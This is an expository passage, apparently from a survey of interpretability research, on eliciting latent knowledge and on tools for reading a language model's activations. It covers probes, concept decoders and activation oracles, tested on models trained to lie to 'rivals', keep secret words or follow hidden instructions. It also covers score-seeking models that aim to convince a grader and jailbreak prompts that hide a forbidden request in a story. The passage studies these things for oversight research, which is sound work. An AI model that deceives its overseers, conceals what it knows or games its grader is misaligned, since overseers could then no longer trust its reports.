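The theorem rules out a guarantee that training will avoid producing a human simulator, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. It applies only to methods that don't distinguish between equally capable agents, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine how a reporter gets its answers.

### Would a simpler reporter be more honest?

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the direct translator when both reporters fit the data. One is to penalise complexity, so that training minimises

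error on the questions + λ × complexity of the reporter

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The two reporters make equally few errors, so the simpler one wins. At first sight that should be the direct translator. The human simulator needs a complete model of how people reason about the world, while the translator only has to find each human concept in the predictor's network.

Suppose a description of the human model takes 1,000 pages, and the reporter has to handle 100 concepts. If each concept takes one page to translate, the direct translator needs 100 pages, far fewer than the simulator's 1,000. But the length of the translation depends on how the predictor represents the world. If it represents the world as solid objects, each concept may take a page to translate, and if it represents the world as atoms, each may take 20. The translator then needs 2,000 pages, while the simulator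 still needs 1,000, because the human model doesn't depend on the predictor's representation.

Restricting the reporter to a single question doesn't remove the problem. The human simulator still needs most of its 1,000 pages to answer one question, but if the predictor is strange enough, translating even one concept could take more pages than that. So the penalty could favour the human simulator for the most advanced predictors, which are the ones people most need help to understand.

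"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that this example isn't very realistic. It looks for a method that works however the predictor thinks, so it rejects any proposal with one plausible counterexample. This standard is much stricter than requiring that a method usually work, and a complexity penalty could still help in practice. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a method meeting the standard exists.

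The same problem arises with the medical model if an overseer asks a decoder whether a reply was the best one for the patient. Doctors can label the easy conversations, but in the hard ones a human simulator would answer "yes" whenever the reply would convince a doctor. If doctors also grade the replies, a score-seeking model would produce replies that convince them.

Questions about the model's aim are harder to answer than questions about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues deliberately kept to questions about the outside world and set aside what an AI is "trying" to do. A reporter can at least learn about the diamond from easy cases, but even a simple conversation may not be an easy case for judging the model's aim. Reliable labels would have to come from somewhere else, such as model organisms.

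### Alice, Bob and the middle layers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built a version of the problem in which they could measure success. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. The resulting 96 models learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" did. In the addition set, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 34 + 21 = 55 and accepts 34 + 21 = 65.

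The researchers trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob's name. The easy questions stand for those that people can check. The score was AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The best method scored 0.79. A probe trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The share of the gap that the best method recovered was therefore

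(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

or 75% by the researchers' own calculation, which used unrounded figures. When the test questions were no harder than the training ones, it recovered 89%. So the models still represented most of the truth while they were giving wrong answers, and probes that had never seen Bob's name could find it.

In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could have learned to read either. Probes on middle layers mostly followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the output. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well on its training questions as at the best layer.

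Christiano and colleagues had considered a similar idea, penalising a reporter for relying on things the predictor computes late, since a predictor may compute where the diamond is before it computes what the camera will show. Their counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that no person will believe the diamond was stolen, even though it is still uncertain whether the robber will steal it. A reporter rewarded for answering early could rely on what people will believe and report that the diamond is safe. Mallen and colleagues' result is good evidence that early layers help in models like theirs, but it can't rule out a case like this one.

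Their test is also easier than the vault because the wrong answer that a probe might learn is the model's own output, which researchers can compare directly with the probe's answers. In the vault, the wrong answer is what a person would believe. A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person, but it could read a representation of human beliefs if the subject model already has one.

### Flagging answers that come from an unusual process

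Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's answers without working out the truth. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer for Alice's easy questions, fitted a normal distribution to them, and flagged any question whose outputs lay far from that distribution. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors could succeed just by noticing a different name, because every normal example had contained "Alice". They replaced "Alice" and "Bob" with 16 names like Alice and 16 like Bob, and tested the detectors on names that hadn't appeared in their training data. In a comparison on Mistral 7B, detection got worse or didn't improve on all but one set of questions. Some detectors still did well on some tasks, particularly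 arithmetic, but none worked across all models and tasks.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had hoped that this approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, could show when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that nobody has managed to state that hope as a precise mathematical conjecture, and that the approach is mostly set aside for now. ARC is concentrating on estimating from a model's weights how often it would behave badly, without assuming that its behaviour on new inputs will resemble its behaviour on tested ones.

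### When two labels are the same

The ambiguity that Mallen and colleagues noticed can completely reverse a probe's predictions. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the prompt gives Gemma-2-9B a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user is either an ally or a rival. Training rewarded the model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it lied to rivals every time. When a probe is trained only on conversations with allies, its labels are both the true value and the answer the model should give. With rivals, those two are always opposites, so the probe's AUROC for one is 1 minus its AUROC for the other.

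At the final layer, this probe scored 0.006 for the truth, which is 0.994 for the answer the model should give. Another probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, scored 1.000 for the truth on the same activations. An overseer who expected the first probe to detect truth might therefore wrongly conclude that the model had erased or disguised what it knew. The first probe did detect the truth at earlier layers, as in the Alice and Bob experiments.

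The overseer wouldn't have found the problem with the usual checks. In a related test, Llama-3.1-8B was instructed to deceive rivals. Two probes were perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080. Control tasks wouldn't be enough either, since a probe can read a real property of the activations without memorising anything and still be mislabelled.

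The main experiment is limited because the secret value is in the prompt, so the successful probe may be reading a copy of it. When Gemma had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation did no better than chance up to layer 16 but was perfect in deeper layers. This suggests that the probe was reading a result the model had computed. However, the model in that test had been instructed to deceive, and it deceived only some of the time.

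Training a probe on both kinds of conversation is also difficult in practice, because it requires examples in which the model lied and somebody knows the truth. If nobody has yet caught the medical model giving a misleading answer, the overseer has no such examples.

Researchers have therefore looked for methods that need only easy labels, or none. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of these methods on data in which something other than truth stands out. One dataset contained statements by public figures, labeled for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, most methods sorted the statements by politics. No method was reliable on any of the paper's challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. A decoder that has to separate "true"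 from "what a doctor would believe" could succeed or fail depending on which of the two the subject model represents more prominently.

### Describing a better overseer

Another approach lets the model adapt to its evaluator but describes the evaluator to it. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) added a description of the evaluator's weaknesses to each training example, then described a better evaluator when they used the model. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to decide whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. The reward for agreeing with a wrong answer varied, and a label in the prompt showed how suggestible the evaluator was. With the label set to 0% at test time, the model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% after training without labels, although three of the nine training runs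 failed.

This amounts to asking a human simulator to simulate someone who can't be fooled. It worked on sums that the model could do, and the training included evaluators who rewarded correcting the user more than agreeing. In the vault example, every available evaluator can be fooled, so the model would have to extrapolate from their feedback to that of someone who can't.

### Same answers, different reasons

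Many proposals for supervising advanced AI depend on outputs. For example, two models might debate which of their answers is better, or a model might break its work into steps that people can check. These methods work only if a judge can tell a good model's outputs from a bad model's. If the judge can't, the only remaining evidence is how each model arrived at its outputs, which is the argument for overseeing a model's cognition as well as its behaviour.

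This problem is easier to study with classifiers. Two classifiers are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs if they give the same answer to every input in it. The overseer has to find out which one is doing the intended task without any labelled examples on which they disagree. The direct translator and the human simulator are behaviourally identical on easy questions. The two versions of the medical model pose the same problem in conversations where their replies agree, although they write text instead of choosing labels.

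Researchers tested a method called SHIFT on a simple case. They trained a classifier on top of a small language model, Pythia-70M, to distinguish biographies of professors from those of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the labels as well as profession did. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's answers matched gender 87% of the time and profession only 62%.

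To correct this without using the balanced set, the researchers broke down the model's activations with sparse autoencoders and found the 67 dictionary items that contributed most to the classifier's answers. They inspected the texts that activated each item and the words it promoted, and judged that 55 were about gender. Switching off those 55 raised accuracy on profession to 89%. Retraining the classifier's last step with those items still off raised it to 93%, as good as a classifier trained on balanced data.

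The method worked because a person can easily tell an item about gender from one about nursing. But an item for "true" and an item for "true according to well-informed people" would be active on nearly the same texts, so an overseer who read those texts still couldn't tell which was which. To distinguish them, researchers might have to trace what each item is computed from and what it affects later in the network.

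The prospects are better when the unwanted method needs a concept that the intended one doesn't. For example, a classifier has to represent the camera if it answers from the camera's picture, but may not need to if it tracks the diamond itself. Similarly, a medical model needs some representation of its grader if it aims for a high score, but not if it aims for the patient's recovery. If items about the grader help determine the advice in ordinary conversations, the overseer has reason to be suspicious even though the advice is good.

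## Predictive Concept Decoders: an interpretability assistant trained on outputs

A decoder trained on people's answers can learn their mistakes. Training it to predict text avoids this, because the document itself shows the correct next word, but doesn't teach the decoder to report a goal that leaves the text unchanged. Predictive Concept Decoders are the most developed attempt to build an overseer's assistant this way. The paper that introduces them also reports an experiment that comes close to measuring what is lost by training on outputs.

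### Two simpler tools trained on outputs

The logit lens applies a language model's final scoring step to a middle layer, to find which tokens the model would favour at that point. It often fails, because middle layers don't store information in the format that the last step needs. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, therefore translated each layer's activations before scoring them:

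h′ = Ah + b

Training chooses the table A and the list b so that the scores computed from h′ match the model's final prediction. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. It is zero if they agree, and 0.21 bits if the model gives two tokens even odds and the lens gives 75% to one and 25% to the other. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not reward the lens for learning more than the model had learned, as training a probe on correct labels can. They also tested whether the lens and the model rely on the same directions. In one layer of a small model, Pythia 410M, directions that influenced the lens more also tended to influence the model more (a rank correlation of 0.89), and none influenced the lens alone. The match was looser among the directions that influenced the lens least, which still had some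 effect on the model's output.

The tuned lens can also show something that the output doesn't. When prompts contained worked examples with wrong answers, the accuracy of several models peaked in an early layer and fell to chance by the last one, so a tool trained only on outputs recovered better answers than the models gave. It could do this because an answer that the model drops is still a candidate for the next token, probably in much the same format as the answers it keeps. The lens could show a goal only through the words that the goal makes likely, since the goal itself isn't a candidate for the next token.

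Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, applied the same target to sparse autoencoders. They put each rewritten activation back into the model and penalised the change in the model's predictions, regardless of how accurately the activation was reproduced. In one layer of GPT-2 Small, a standard dictionary needed an average of 69.4 active items per token to preserve a given level of performance, while theirs needed 27.5. But training again from a different random start produced quite different items, and the model reached its usual predictions through unusual activations in later layers. They corrected this by also penalising changes to the later activations, which raised the number of active items to 36.8 and made dictionaries from different starts resemble each other.

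This corrected version shows what training on outputs can discard. In a later layer of GPT-2 Small, the researchers looked at the direction along which activations vary most. The standard dictionary reproduced it faithfully. The corrected one did so at the first token of a text, where activations are unusually large, but poorly everywhere else (a correlation of 0.26 with the original). When the researchers swapped in values from other texts at those other positions, the model's output barely changed, and it changed less than for any other of the 30 directions with the most variation. So the dictionary had dropped a prominent part of the activations because it hardly affected the output. Braun and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the standard dictionary had a cluster of 593 items that pointed partly away from that direction, while theirs had two in the same region. It is more worrying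 for an overseer looking for a goal that hasn't yet shown in the model's outputs, because the training might discard that too.

### From activations to sixteen concepts

The Predictive Concept Decoder, which Huang and colleagues built at the research lab Transluce and published in December 2025, has two parts that train together. An encoder turns the subject model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder uses the list to predict text or answer questions. The subject model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the encoder reads its activations at layer 15. For each token's activation a, the encoder computes

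a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

The table W_enc has one row for each of the 32,768 concepts, so multiplying it by the activation gives every concept a score, which b then adjusts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. W_emb turns what is left back into a list of 4,096 numbers. With only four concepts and room for two, the encoder might treat the message from the woman with the stiff neck like this:

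| Concept | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Infection | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Polite request | 0.9 | 0 |
| A grader will score the reply | 0.2 | 0 |

The new list a′ is then 3.1 times the vector for fever plus 1.4 times the vector for infection. It contains nothing about the grader, so the decoder can't distinguish a weak signal about the grader from no signal.

The decoder has the same design as LatentQA's, except that it reads the a′ lists instead of the full activations. The encoder has no access to the question that follows, so it has to choose concepts useful for many questions. An overseer can inspect the chosen concepts separately, because another language model has written a description of each one from the passages that activate it most.

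### What pretraining rewards

The first stage of training uses passages of web text cut into three pieces of 16 tokens each: a prefix, a middle and a suffix. The subject model reads the prefix and the middle. The encoder takes the activations at the middle tokens and reduces them to at most 256 active concepts, 16 for each token. From these, the decoder predicts the suffix one token at a time, and it always has the real earlier tokens of the suffix to go on:

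loss = −Σₜ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, a′)

Here sₜ is the t-th token of the suffix. The decoder doesn't receive the prefix or the middle as text. If the passage is a recipe for soup, the decoder can learn that only from the concepts, so training strongly rewards the encoder for passing on what the subject model has just read. This information is useful, but it is also most of what a decoder needs for text inversion. The prefix is a partial exception, because the decoder can learn about those first 16 tokens only from what the subject model carried forward to the middle.

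The correct suffix is the web page's own text, which the subject model had no part in writing. Huang and colleagues expected better results from training the decoder to match the subject model's probabilities for the suffix. But in a comparison on 18 million tokens, concept quality levelled off earlier with that method, so they kept the web text.

Even the subject model's own probabilities would have contained little information about its goals as an assistant. Since Llama is a chat model, the researchers presented every passage as the beginning of a user's message, so Llama never wrote a reply. If the medical model were handled the same way, it would give no advice during this stage, and a goal that shapes its advice would have little opportunity to affect what the decoder had to predict.

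In a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts fell out of use. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues added a loss term, unrelated to predicting text, that pushes concepts unused for the last million tokens towards activations they already nearly match. This kept over 90% of the concepts in use. In principle, the term could revive a concept for a goal that no output reveals. But that concept would still have to rank among the top 16, and the prediction loss would not train the encoder to keep it there.

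### Questions about beliefs that had already shown

After this stage the decoder can continue a text but hasn't learned to answer questions about the subject model. Huang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions and answers from *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Transluce project on what language models assume about their users. In one example, the system prompt includes the fact that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. The decoder gets activations only from the user's question and has to report what the subject model assumes about the user's exercise habits.

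Writing the right answer requires knowing what the subject model assumes. Choi and colleagues define a revealed belief as one that shows in the model's own replies. They had Llama answer the user and had another model judge what the reply assumed. They kept an item only if the reply reflected the fact in the system prompt, and did so more than it would have without that prompt. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they kept 78,964 of 399,232 items, about one in five.

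These labels are more reliable than LatentQA's, which described an instruction whether or not the model had adopted it. However, the filter removes every case in which the model formed a belief that its reply didn't show. The decoder therefore never trains on a labelled example of such a belief, which is what the overseer most wants to find. Some of the discarded items may have been such cases, and in others Llama may have ignored the system prompt, but the filter can't distinguish between them.

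The remaining beliefs can include ones the model won't state when asked. Choi and colleagues trained decoders without a bottleneck on this data and tested them on real conversations, where clues about the user are subtle. A decoder for the 70-billion-parameter Llama identified the user's gender 47% of the time. Asking the model an open-ended question gave the right answer 26% of the time, and a multiple-choice question 6%. For the smaller Llama, a decoder's answers matched the user's actual gender in 61% of cases and the gender that Llama's replies assumed in 73%, so they tracked the model's belief more closely than the facts. These beliefs show up in what the model writes for the user, such as an imagined biography, even when it avoids the direct question.

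Huang and colleagues tested their decoder on held-out questions about gender and age. With at least 36 million tokens of pretraining, it answered about as accurately as a LatentQA decoder that received the complete activations. The bottleneck therefore lost little of the information needed to identify these traits, all of which had passed the filter for traits that show in the model's replies.

### Jailbreaks, secret hints and injected concepts

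The researchers then tried the decoder on states that the subject model doesn't report when asked about them. Whether the decoder could have found each state in the prompt, and whether the state was about to surface, differs a good deal between the tests:

| Test | Is the answer in the prompt? | Does it show in the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Yes, although one version splits it up | Yes |
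| Secret hints | Yes | The number shows, but not where it came from |
| Injected concepts | No | Not measured for the prompt the decoder read |

A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into giving help it would normally refuse. Huang and colleagues combined 50 forbidden actions with three such tricks and kept the combinations that worked on Llama. The decoder received activations from the prompt, before any reply, and a question such as what the assistant was thinking about. An answer counted as awareness if it named the forbidden action in full. When the trick was to hide the request in a story about a student's dream, the decoder named the action 50% of the time, while the other methods, which included asking Llama itself, all stayed below 30%. (For each method and each trick, the researchers reported whichever of three phrasings worked best.)

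Huang and colleagues give an example in which the prompt was for an essay on flowers whose second sentence had to be about how to print fake money. When asked for one surprising thing on the assistant's mind, the decoder produced "How to print fake money." Those words are in the prompt, so a decoder that had only recovered the prompt's text could have produced the same answer.

Some of the comparison methods used the text of the conversation. The researchers gave Llama a transcript and asked what the assistant had been thinking, and on average it did worse than the decoder. But Llama is poorly suited to this task, because the researchers had selected prompts that confuse it, and it often refuses to discuss harmful transcripts. A stronger model would make a fairer comparison. The selection also removed the prompts that Llama refused, which are needed to test whether the decoder predicts behaviour.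 If the decoder named the forbidden action just as often for those prompts, it would be reporting what the user had asked for, regardless of what Llama was about to do.

In the secret-hint test, the researchers asked Llama for prime numbers far down the list, such as the 9,973rd, which it couldn't supply unaided. They then put the answer in the prompt, called it a top-secret shortcut, and told Llama to pretend to have worked it out. Llama gave the right number, and when asked about shortcuts it tended to invent a clever method. The decoders revealed the hint much more often than Llama did. The Predictive Concept Decoder without its bottleneck had the best results, closely followed by LatentQA. With the bottleneck, which limited it to 16 concepts per token, it had some success after 72 million tokens of pretraining and hardly any with less.

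Here the subject model clearly used the hint, since it failed without it and succeeded with it. It is less clear that the decoder detected this, because its answers repeated the phrase "top-secret shortcut" and the advice to pretend, both of which came from the prompt. A decoder that detects use of the hint should answer differently when Llama already knows the answer, or when Llama ignores the hint and gives another number. An overseer of the medical model would need the same comparison, because a conversation can mention a grader that has no influence on the advice.

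The injected concepts are better evidence that the decoder reads activations, because the user's message was only "Hi." and contained nothing about the concept to recover. The researchers made each injected vector by taking the activations for a short passage that hinted at a concept and subtracting those for a similar passage that didn't. Given the Fibonacci vector, the decoder talked about the Fibonacci sequence and the golden ratio, but given the dog vector, it talked about virtual assistants. With more pretraining, the decoder's success through the 16-concept bottleneck rose until it equalled its success without the bottleneck. The researchers didn't measure whether the vectors would have changed Llama's ordinary reply to "Hi.", so it is unclear whether the decoder reported a state that wouldn't have shown in the output.

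Together with the jailbreak results, these tests also show that the bottleneck discards information the decoder could use. One jailbreak splits the forbidden phrase into three separately labelled words. Removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's awareness of this jailbreak, even though the decoder had never been trained without one. Letting through 32 concepts instead of 16 also tended to raise awareness of the jailbreaks. The information was in the activations and was about to shape the reply, but much of it was not captured by the 16 concepts. Information about a goal that had no effect on the reply would be even less likely to get through.

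In the same data, the Predictive Concept Decoder with its bottleneck removed did better on average than LatentQA, although the two then had the same architecture and Huang and colleagues had trained both on the same text and questions. They suggest that training through the bottleneck had forced the decoder to attend to finer-grained concepts. Two decoders with the same training target can therefore differ in what they report beyond that target, so a better training method might bring out more.

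### What changing the target did to the dictionary

Huang and colleagues judged the encoder's dictionary on interpretability and coverage. To measure interpretability, they had one model describe a concept from the passages that activated it most, and another predict from the description alone where the concept would be active in new passages. To measure coverage, they took pairs of user traits, such as married and divorced, and looked for the single concept that best told them apart. A dictionary with good coverage has a distinguishing concept for most pairs.

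Below 36 million training tokens, the Predictive Concept Decoder's concepts were more interpretable than those of standard sparse autoencoders trained on the same text. Their interpretability then began to level off, and an autoencoder with 50 active items overtook them. Allowing the decoder's encoder more active concepts didn't help.

The two systems differ in several ways, so the researchers built intermediate versions to find the cause. They kept the autoencoder but scored it on the subject model's output probabilities, as Braun and colleagues had done, instead of on the activations. They scored one version on the probabilities at the tokens whose activations it had rewritten, and another on the probabilities at the tokens that followed. Both levelled off as the Predictive Concept Decoder did, and their coverage of user traits got worse with more training data.

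This is the closest available test of the argument that nothing in output training makes a tool keep some states. The first intermediate version differs little from a standard autoencoder except in its target, so the target is the likely cause. The decline also makes sense, because a user's marital status rarely helps predict the next few words of a web page, and as training continues, an output-trained dictionary can use the space for something that does.

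Other explanations are possible. Huang and colleagues suggest that the task is too easy. Loss of active concepts could also contribute, since the Predictive Concept Decoder's own coverage fell between 36 and 72 million tokens without the extra term that revives inactive concepts. Coverage of ordinary user traits is also only a rough guide to coverage of goals.

Huang and colleagues also used the injected concepts to compare the output-trained dictionary with a standard autoencoder. For each concept's vector, they took the 16 entries in each dictionary that matched it best and checked whether their descriptions were related to the concept. Both dictionaries reliably contained at least one related entry, but the standard autoencoder had more that were directly relevant. The researchers conclude that standard autoencoders may still be the best dictionaries for studying a model's activations.

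Braun and colleagues found that training on outputs worked better, but they measured how few items are needed to preserve a model's performance. That is the right measure for someone who wants a short explanation of what the model does now, but such an explanation leaves out the items needed to find a goal that might matter later.

The overseer can't simply substitute the other dictionary. When Huang and colleagues used a standard autoencoder as a fixed encoder and trained a decoder on its concepts, the decoder did poorly at answering questions about users. The encoder and decoder seem to need training together. Training them on both outputs and activations might help. Braun and colleagues improved their dictionaries in a similar way, by adding later activations to the target, but they did this to keep the computation on its normal route, not to preserve silent states.

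### Did the model refuse for legal reasons?

Everything the decoder learns about the subject model passes through a list of concepts, so besides compressing information, the bottleneck lets an overseer check a surprising answer against that list. Huang and colleagues tried this on 50 harmful requests that Llama refuses, usually with an explanation about the user's safety. They asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself. About half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, the most active concepts included one whose description contains "legal or formal contexts" and "circumstances of responsibility".

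If this is right, the model's motive differs from its stated one, which is the sort of discovery an overseer hopes to make. The same question could arise for the medical model, because its advice to go to hospital at once protects both the patient and the company. But the evidence is weak at several points.

The concept's complete description begins with the full stop and ends with references to future events. A concept that is active on punctuation could be active in almost any request. If it were also active in 45 out of 50 harmless requests, finding it in 48 out of 50 harmful ones would mean very little, and this comparison would be easy to make. The question may also have partly prompted the mention of liability, which is an obvious thing to bring up once someone has suggested that a company's assistant is concerned about itself. The requests were also for help with crimes, so any competent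 reader would represent something about the law, and inferring a motive from that would be applying the decoder's dictum.

Huang and colleagues argue that the concept's description is independent evidence because the process that produced it didn't involve the decoder. The description is independent in that respect, but the decoder's answer and the list of active concepts both come from one encoder, and the decoder received that list as input when it answered. Agreement between them suggests that the decoder used the list instead of guessing, but it can't show that the subject model refused because of what was on the list.

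Two interventions would test separate parts of the claim. An overseer could delete the legal concept from the list and ask the decoder again, to see whether its answer depends on that concept. The overseer could also remove the matching direction from Llama's activations and see whether Llama still refuses, with random directions as a control. Huang and colleagues did neither. They acknowledge that it is hard to design an experiment that shows why a model refused, and they call the finding preliminary in their summary.

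The contrast that Højmark and colleagues used for graders could be adapted here. One copy of Llama would be trained on invented documents in which the law holds AI companies responsible for whatever their models write, and another on documents in which the law exempts them entirely. If liability is part of the reason Llama refuses, the second copy should refuse less often. The documents would have to avoid suggesting that the acts themselves had become less harmful, or a model that refuses only for safety reasons might also refuse less often.

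### An error that researchers had already traced

The same method looks much better on an arithmetic problem. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Huang and colleagues gave Llama a set of these comparisons and asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts the model was considering. The decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. This suggests that Llama treats the numbers partly as dates, which would explain the error, since 11 September comes after 9 September.

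In earlier work on this error, some of the same researchers found neurons related to dates, and suppressing those neurons made Llama's comparisons correct. So the information about dates was both decodable and used by the model, and the decoder's answer identified a real cause of the error.

The correlational evidence in the two studies is almost equally strong, with a relevant concept active in 96% of the refusals and in over 90% of the comparisons. The explanation about dates is credible because of the earlier intervention. The other explanation had no such support, and an overseer couldn't have learned of this difference from the decoder's output. A confirmed case gives some reason to take the decoder's other answers seriously, but less than it would if the researchers hadn't known what to look for. They asked specifically about non-numerical concepts, which an overseer with no idea what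 was wrong would be unlikely to do. They also knew there was something to explain only because the error had appeared in Llama's answers.

### Does competence imply understanding?

Huang and colleagues argue for training assistants on tasks whose results researchers can check. They write that an assistant that succeeds at such a task must have learned something true about the model's internal structure, so that "its competence implies understanding". This has to be right in a weak sense, because a decoder that predicts text better with a model's activations than without them has learned something about what they contain.

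The decoder's loss fell steadily during pretraining, but this alone doesn't show how much it learned from the activations, because it was also getting better at continuing web pages from the earlier words of the suffix. Training a second decoder on noise with the same structure as the activations would show how much of the improvement came from predicting text this way. The brain-to-text systems scored well on the same kind of measure, and several did equally well on noise.

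The results of Braun and colleagues count against any stronger reading. Dictionaries trained from different random starts preserved the model's predictions about equally well, but they contained different items and changed how the later layers reached those predictions. If reproducing the outputs required correctly representing how the model produces them, the dictionaries should have agreed. They agreed only when the training target also included some of the intermediate steps.

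Choi and colleagues tested competence more directly. They argue that a decoder's answers should match the beliefs that the model's behaviour reveals, and that changing the activations so that the decoder gives a different answer should change the behaviour to match. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the decoder reported, for example, a different gender for the user, then had the subject model reply from the adjusted activations. They did this with two decoders that were about equally good at reading the original belief. With the decoder that read every layer, the subject model's replies shifted towards the new gender. With the one that read only layer 15, the replies hardly shifted, although the decoder's answer had changed completely.

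The Predictive Concept Decoder also reads only layer 15, and by that layer Llama may have copied the information to other token positions, so the failed edits don't prove that Llama makes no use of it. They do show that a decoder can answer questions accurately without having learned which changes to the activations would alter the model's behaviour. The tuned lens has better support on this point, because Belrose and colleagues removed the directions it relied on and measured the effect on the model.

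The claim doesn't help with a goal that never surfaces in the training data, because a decoder can be fully competent without learning about the goal. The other tasks that Huang and colleagues propose are more promising. In one, an assistant would receive a description of a behaviour and choose neurons to switch off. It would be rewarded for changing that behaviour as much as possible and everything else as little as possible. To do this, it would have to learn what the neurons do, which a decoder trained on ordinary text doesn't have to do.

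Researchers could also train a decoder to predict what a model will write after they have altered its activations. Some states that don't affect ordinary outputs would affect these, much as an experimenter's flash may expose a memory that ongoing brain activity doesn't show. If strengthening the medical model's representation of its grader changed its advice, training would reward the decoder for learning how that model responds to graders, but only if the researchers included that alteration or a similar one. They would also need to check that the altered activations hadn't set off components that never operate in a real conversation, as happened in the toy circuit of Grant and colleagues.

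## Activation oracles: reading secrets or reading back the text

Like a LatentQA decoder, an activation oracle answers questions about a subject model's activations, but it is trained on a much broader mix of tasks. Karvonen and colleagues published the method in December 2025 and tested it on models trained to keep secrets. The oracles named some of the secrets. Researchers have since argued about where such answers come from, because an oracle can often produce them by recovering the text the subject model was reading or by drawing on its own general knowledge.

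### Training an oracle

An oracle starts as a copy of the subject model. To ask it about three activations from layer 18, a researcher writes a prompt that contains the layer number, three question marks as placeholders, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Once the oracle has run this prompt through its first two layers, the researcher's code adds one of the subject model's activations at each placeholder:

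h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here v is the subject model's activation, h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, and the double bars mean length. If v is (3, 4), which has length 5, and h has length 10, the code adds (6, 8).

LatentQA replaces h with v instead. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that at the second layer, the activations at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training. Adding a rescaled v prevents this but discards v's length, so (0.3, 0.4) and (3, 4) become the same input to the oracle. This matters most when researchers feed in the difference between two models' activations, because a trivial difference is rescaled to the same length as a large one.

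Each oracle trained on about a million examples of three kinds:

| Training task | Examples | What the oracle must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a system prompt (LatentQA's data) | 64,000 | "Formal and professional", when the question is about the assistant's tone |
| Classification | 336,000 | "Yes" or "No", for instance to whether a film review is negative |
| Nearby text | 600,000 | The words just before or just after the passage that the activations came from |

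The third task seems to teach something general. Karvonen and colleagues trained two oracles on 400,000 examples each, and the one trained with 60% of its examples on nearby text did better on most tests than the one trained only on labelled questions.

But training an oracle on 600,000 examples of recovering nearby text also prepares it well for text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues knew of this risk, so they supplied only a single activation in two-thirds of the classification examples. An oracle given the whole sequence could often recover the text and classify the text instead.

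All the training activations came from the ordinary base model. An auditor then points the oracle at a fine-tuned version that may be hiding something. (Training the oracle on the concealing model itself is a different problem, which *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* examines.)

### Secrets that models learned to keep

The secret-keeping models follow designs from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). A Taboo model gives hints about one secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never writes it. A second kind follows an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but won't reveal the instruction. A third behaves as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it.

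Karvonen and colleagues prompted each model to reveal its secret, collected the activations from that prompt, and asked the oracle one direct question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. It recovered the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool. The earlier tools needed a pipeline built by hand for each task, so the oracle was more convenient as well as more accurate.

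Simpler methods did better on some of these secrets. Cywiński and colleagues put words such as "My secret is:" at the start of the model's reply and let it continue, or had it write the user's next message. This exposed the encoded instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time, without access to activations.

The encoded instruction is also poor evidence that the oracle reads anything hidden. The coded string is in the prompt, and Llama 3.3 70B can partly decode Base64 without special training. An oracle made from the same model could recover the string from the activations and decode it on its own.

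Taboo is a better test, since the word appears in neither the prompt nor the training data. But when Cywiński and colleagues made the training conversations, they checked that the hints were good enough to identify the word, and they describe it as easy to infer from what the model writes. The word therefore affects every hint, so it isn't hidden in the way that worries an overseer, as a goal that has never changed an output would be.

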